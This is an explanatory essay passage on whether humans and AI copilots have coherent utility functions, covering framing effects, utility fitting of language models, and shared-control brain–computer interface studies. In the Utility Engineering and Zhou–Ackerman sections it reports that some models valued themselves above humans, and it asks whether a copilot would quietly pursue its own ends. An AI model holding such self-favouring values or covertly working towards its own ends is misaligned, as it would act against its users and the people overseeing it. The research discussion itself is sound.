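The argument assumes that Nadia and the AI each have a utility function, but people often don't behave as if they have one. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Among people who read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Among those who read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. A single utility function for the outcomes can't produce both patterns.

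For language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". There were 500 outcomes in all. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible by the formula

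P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. For example, if two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found values that developers had not intended, including cases where models valued themselves above humans. If a copilot had such values, its ends would differ from the human's, as the argument requires.

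However, the theorems require more than a ranking without cycles. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, and they point out that such preferences determine only the order of the utilities, so any utility function with the same order fits equally well. Harsanyi's theorem and the two-agent theorem require preferences over lotteries that also satisfy independence, and the two-agent theorem requires beliefs that are separable from values.

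*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models' choices under risk change less when testers vary details that should make no difference. It hypothesizes that these models increasingly calculate expected utility, and it finds that they come closer to risk neutrality when they can reason step by step. But the same models are often averse to risk in realistic situations. The paper suggests that the stability may come from the method of calculation rather than a settled attitude to risk. A copilot might then look like a coherent agent when someone asks it about lotteries but behave differently when it orders dinner.

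*Framing Matters* (2026) tests language models in four high-stakes areas and finds that their decisions flip when the same facts are framed differently. Most existing remedies did little to reduce these flips, but a method that acts on the models' internal representations did reduce them. If such a flip affects the choice between the Anchor and the Bell, then whether Nadia and the AI agree depends on how the question is worded.

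In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether these measured preferences affect anything else a model does. They fitted utilities for seven models by the same method, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. AI judges that didn't know the promised outcome compared the entries.

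| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked high, and the small excess over 50% is consistent with chance. They could have done better, since the plea improved their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere. This weakens the case that a copilot would quietly work towards its own ends. However, the models did do worse work for harmful causes, so at least some of what the prompt said about consequences affected their effort. The experiment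 also doesn't rule out that preferences influence direct choices, such as which café to pick when someone asks, and the AI's fitted utilities predict that kind of choice well.

Researchers can also fit utilities to a longer series of actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models that play games, and allows for imperfect decisions. It has to assume how the model expects its partner to behave and the form of the model's utility function. Different assumptions could lead researchers to attribute the same moves to different mixtures of preference, belief and error, much as two descriptions of the robot that booked opera tickets fitted the same choices.

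If either party lacks a utility function, the theorems as stated don't apply to the pair, but a good compromise is no easier to find. The system still has to choose a café, and if its users' preferences depend on how the question is worded, whoever words it gains influence over the answer. Both theorems are therefore best read as describing an idealised pair, which Nadia and a current AI might resemble in some decisions but not others.

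### How working systems divide control

Engineers who build shared control seldom start from two sets of values. Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave an influential description of such systems in 2013. The robot predicts the user's goal, works out how it would move there by itself, and blends its own command with the user's:

command = (1 − α) · user's command + α · robot's command

They called this *policy blending* and argued that α, the robot's share of control, should depend on the user and on how confident the robot is in its prediction.

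Suppose Nadia wants either a cup or a phone, and the robot initially considers them equally likely. Each of her decoded signals points towards the object she wants with probability 0.6 and towards the other with probability 0.4. Each signal towards the cup therefore multiplies the odds that she wants it by 1.5, and five in a row bring the odds to about 7.6:1. The robot is now 88% confident that she wants the cup, and it can take more control.

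The arithmetic is the same as in Critch's theorem, because hypotheses that predict better gain weight, but here the hypotheses are about what one person wants. When the hypothesis that Nadia wants the cup gains weight relative to the hypothesis that she wants the phone, the robot has learned something about what she wants from her own signals. Unlike the result of the imaginary coin flip in Critch's proof, whether Nadia wants the cup is a matter of fact, and she knows the answer.

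Blending commands can also cause a problem unrelated to probabilities. If Nadia steers a wheelchair to the left of a pillar and the robot steers to the right, an even blend drives the wheelchair into the pillar, although both would prefer either route to a collision. Averaging two agents' actions, like averaging their beliefs and values, can produce a result that neither wants.

In 2025, engineers at UCLA published *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a study of two AI copilots for a brain–computer interface that uses electrodes on the scalp. The AI helps to infer what the user intends, according to the UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). One paralysed person and three healthy people completed the experiments. The study's supplement reports that the team tested two more paralysed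 people but did not continue with them because their brain signals varied too little when they attempted leg movements.

One copilot helped people move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. It was a small neural network with a memory for earlier signals. The engineers trained it for 1.2 million steps by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the paralysed participant's performance improved almost fourfold.

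The other copilot worked with a robot arm above a table that held four blocks and four crosses. A camera and an image-recognition model located the blocks and crosses. In one task, each participant had to pick up a block and place it on a cross.

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
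| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The gains were large for all four participants, but that is too few people to say how well the copilots would work for most patients. The paralysed participant still failed in more than two thirds of attempts.

The arm's rule for dividing control was simpler than policy blending. The user steered the arm across the table, and the copilot took over and completed the movement whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of a block it could pick up, or of a cross if it was already holding a block. In the formula, α jumped from 0 to 1 at that distance, however sure the copilot was about the user's goal.

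In some early trials with the paralysed participant, the nearby object also had to score highest on a measure that combined its distance with the direction of the decoded signal. This rule came closer to weighing the evidence about the user's goal, but it did worse. Twice the arm reached a cross and failed to put the block down, and once it passed over the right block and picked up a wrong one.

Neither copilot could use the theorem's weights, even in principle, because the interface decodes the user's signals as a direction and speed, which don't show how likely the user thought anything was. The engineers also don't describe any values for the copilots apart from completing the user's task. Such a system is therefore more like an assistance game than a bargain between two principals. It also keeps the user in the loop throughout, a case that Critch and Russell leave to future work.

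Older systems vary in how much they take over from the user. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found explicit shared control in 18 of the papers it reviewed (27%). At the lowest level, the system only passes sensor information to the user, and at higher levels it partly drives itself. More automation often helps. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which more automation significantly reduced users' workload without making them less accurate.

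But people don't always want the arrangement that performs best. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* discusses systems that take over completely once they detect a particular mental state. These systems can outperform direct control by brain signals, but users preferred to have more control. If Nadia feels the same, she values steering the arm for its own sake as well as for moving blocks. A copilot that counts only successful placements leaves out part of what she wants, even if it always guesses the right block.
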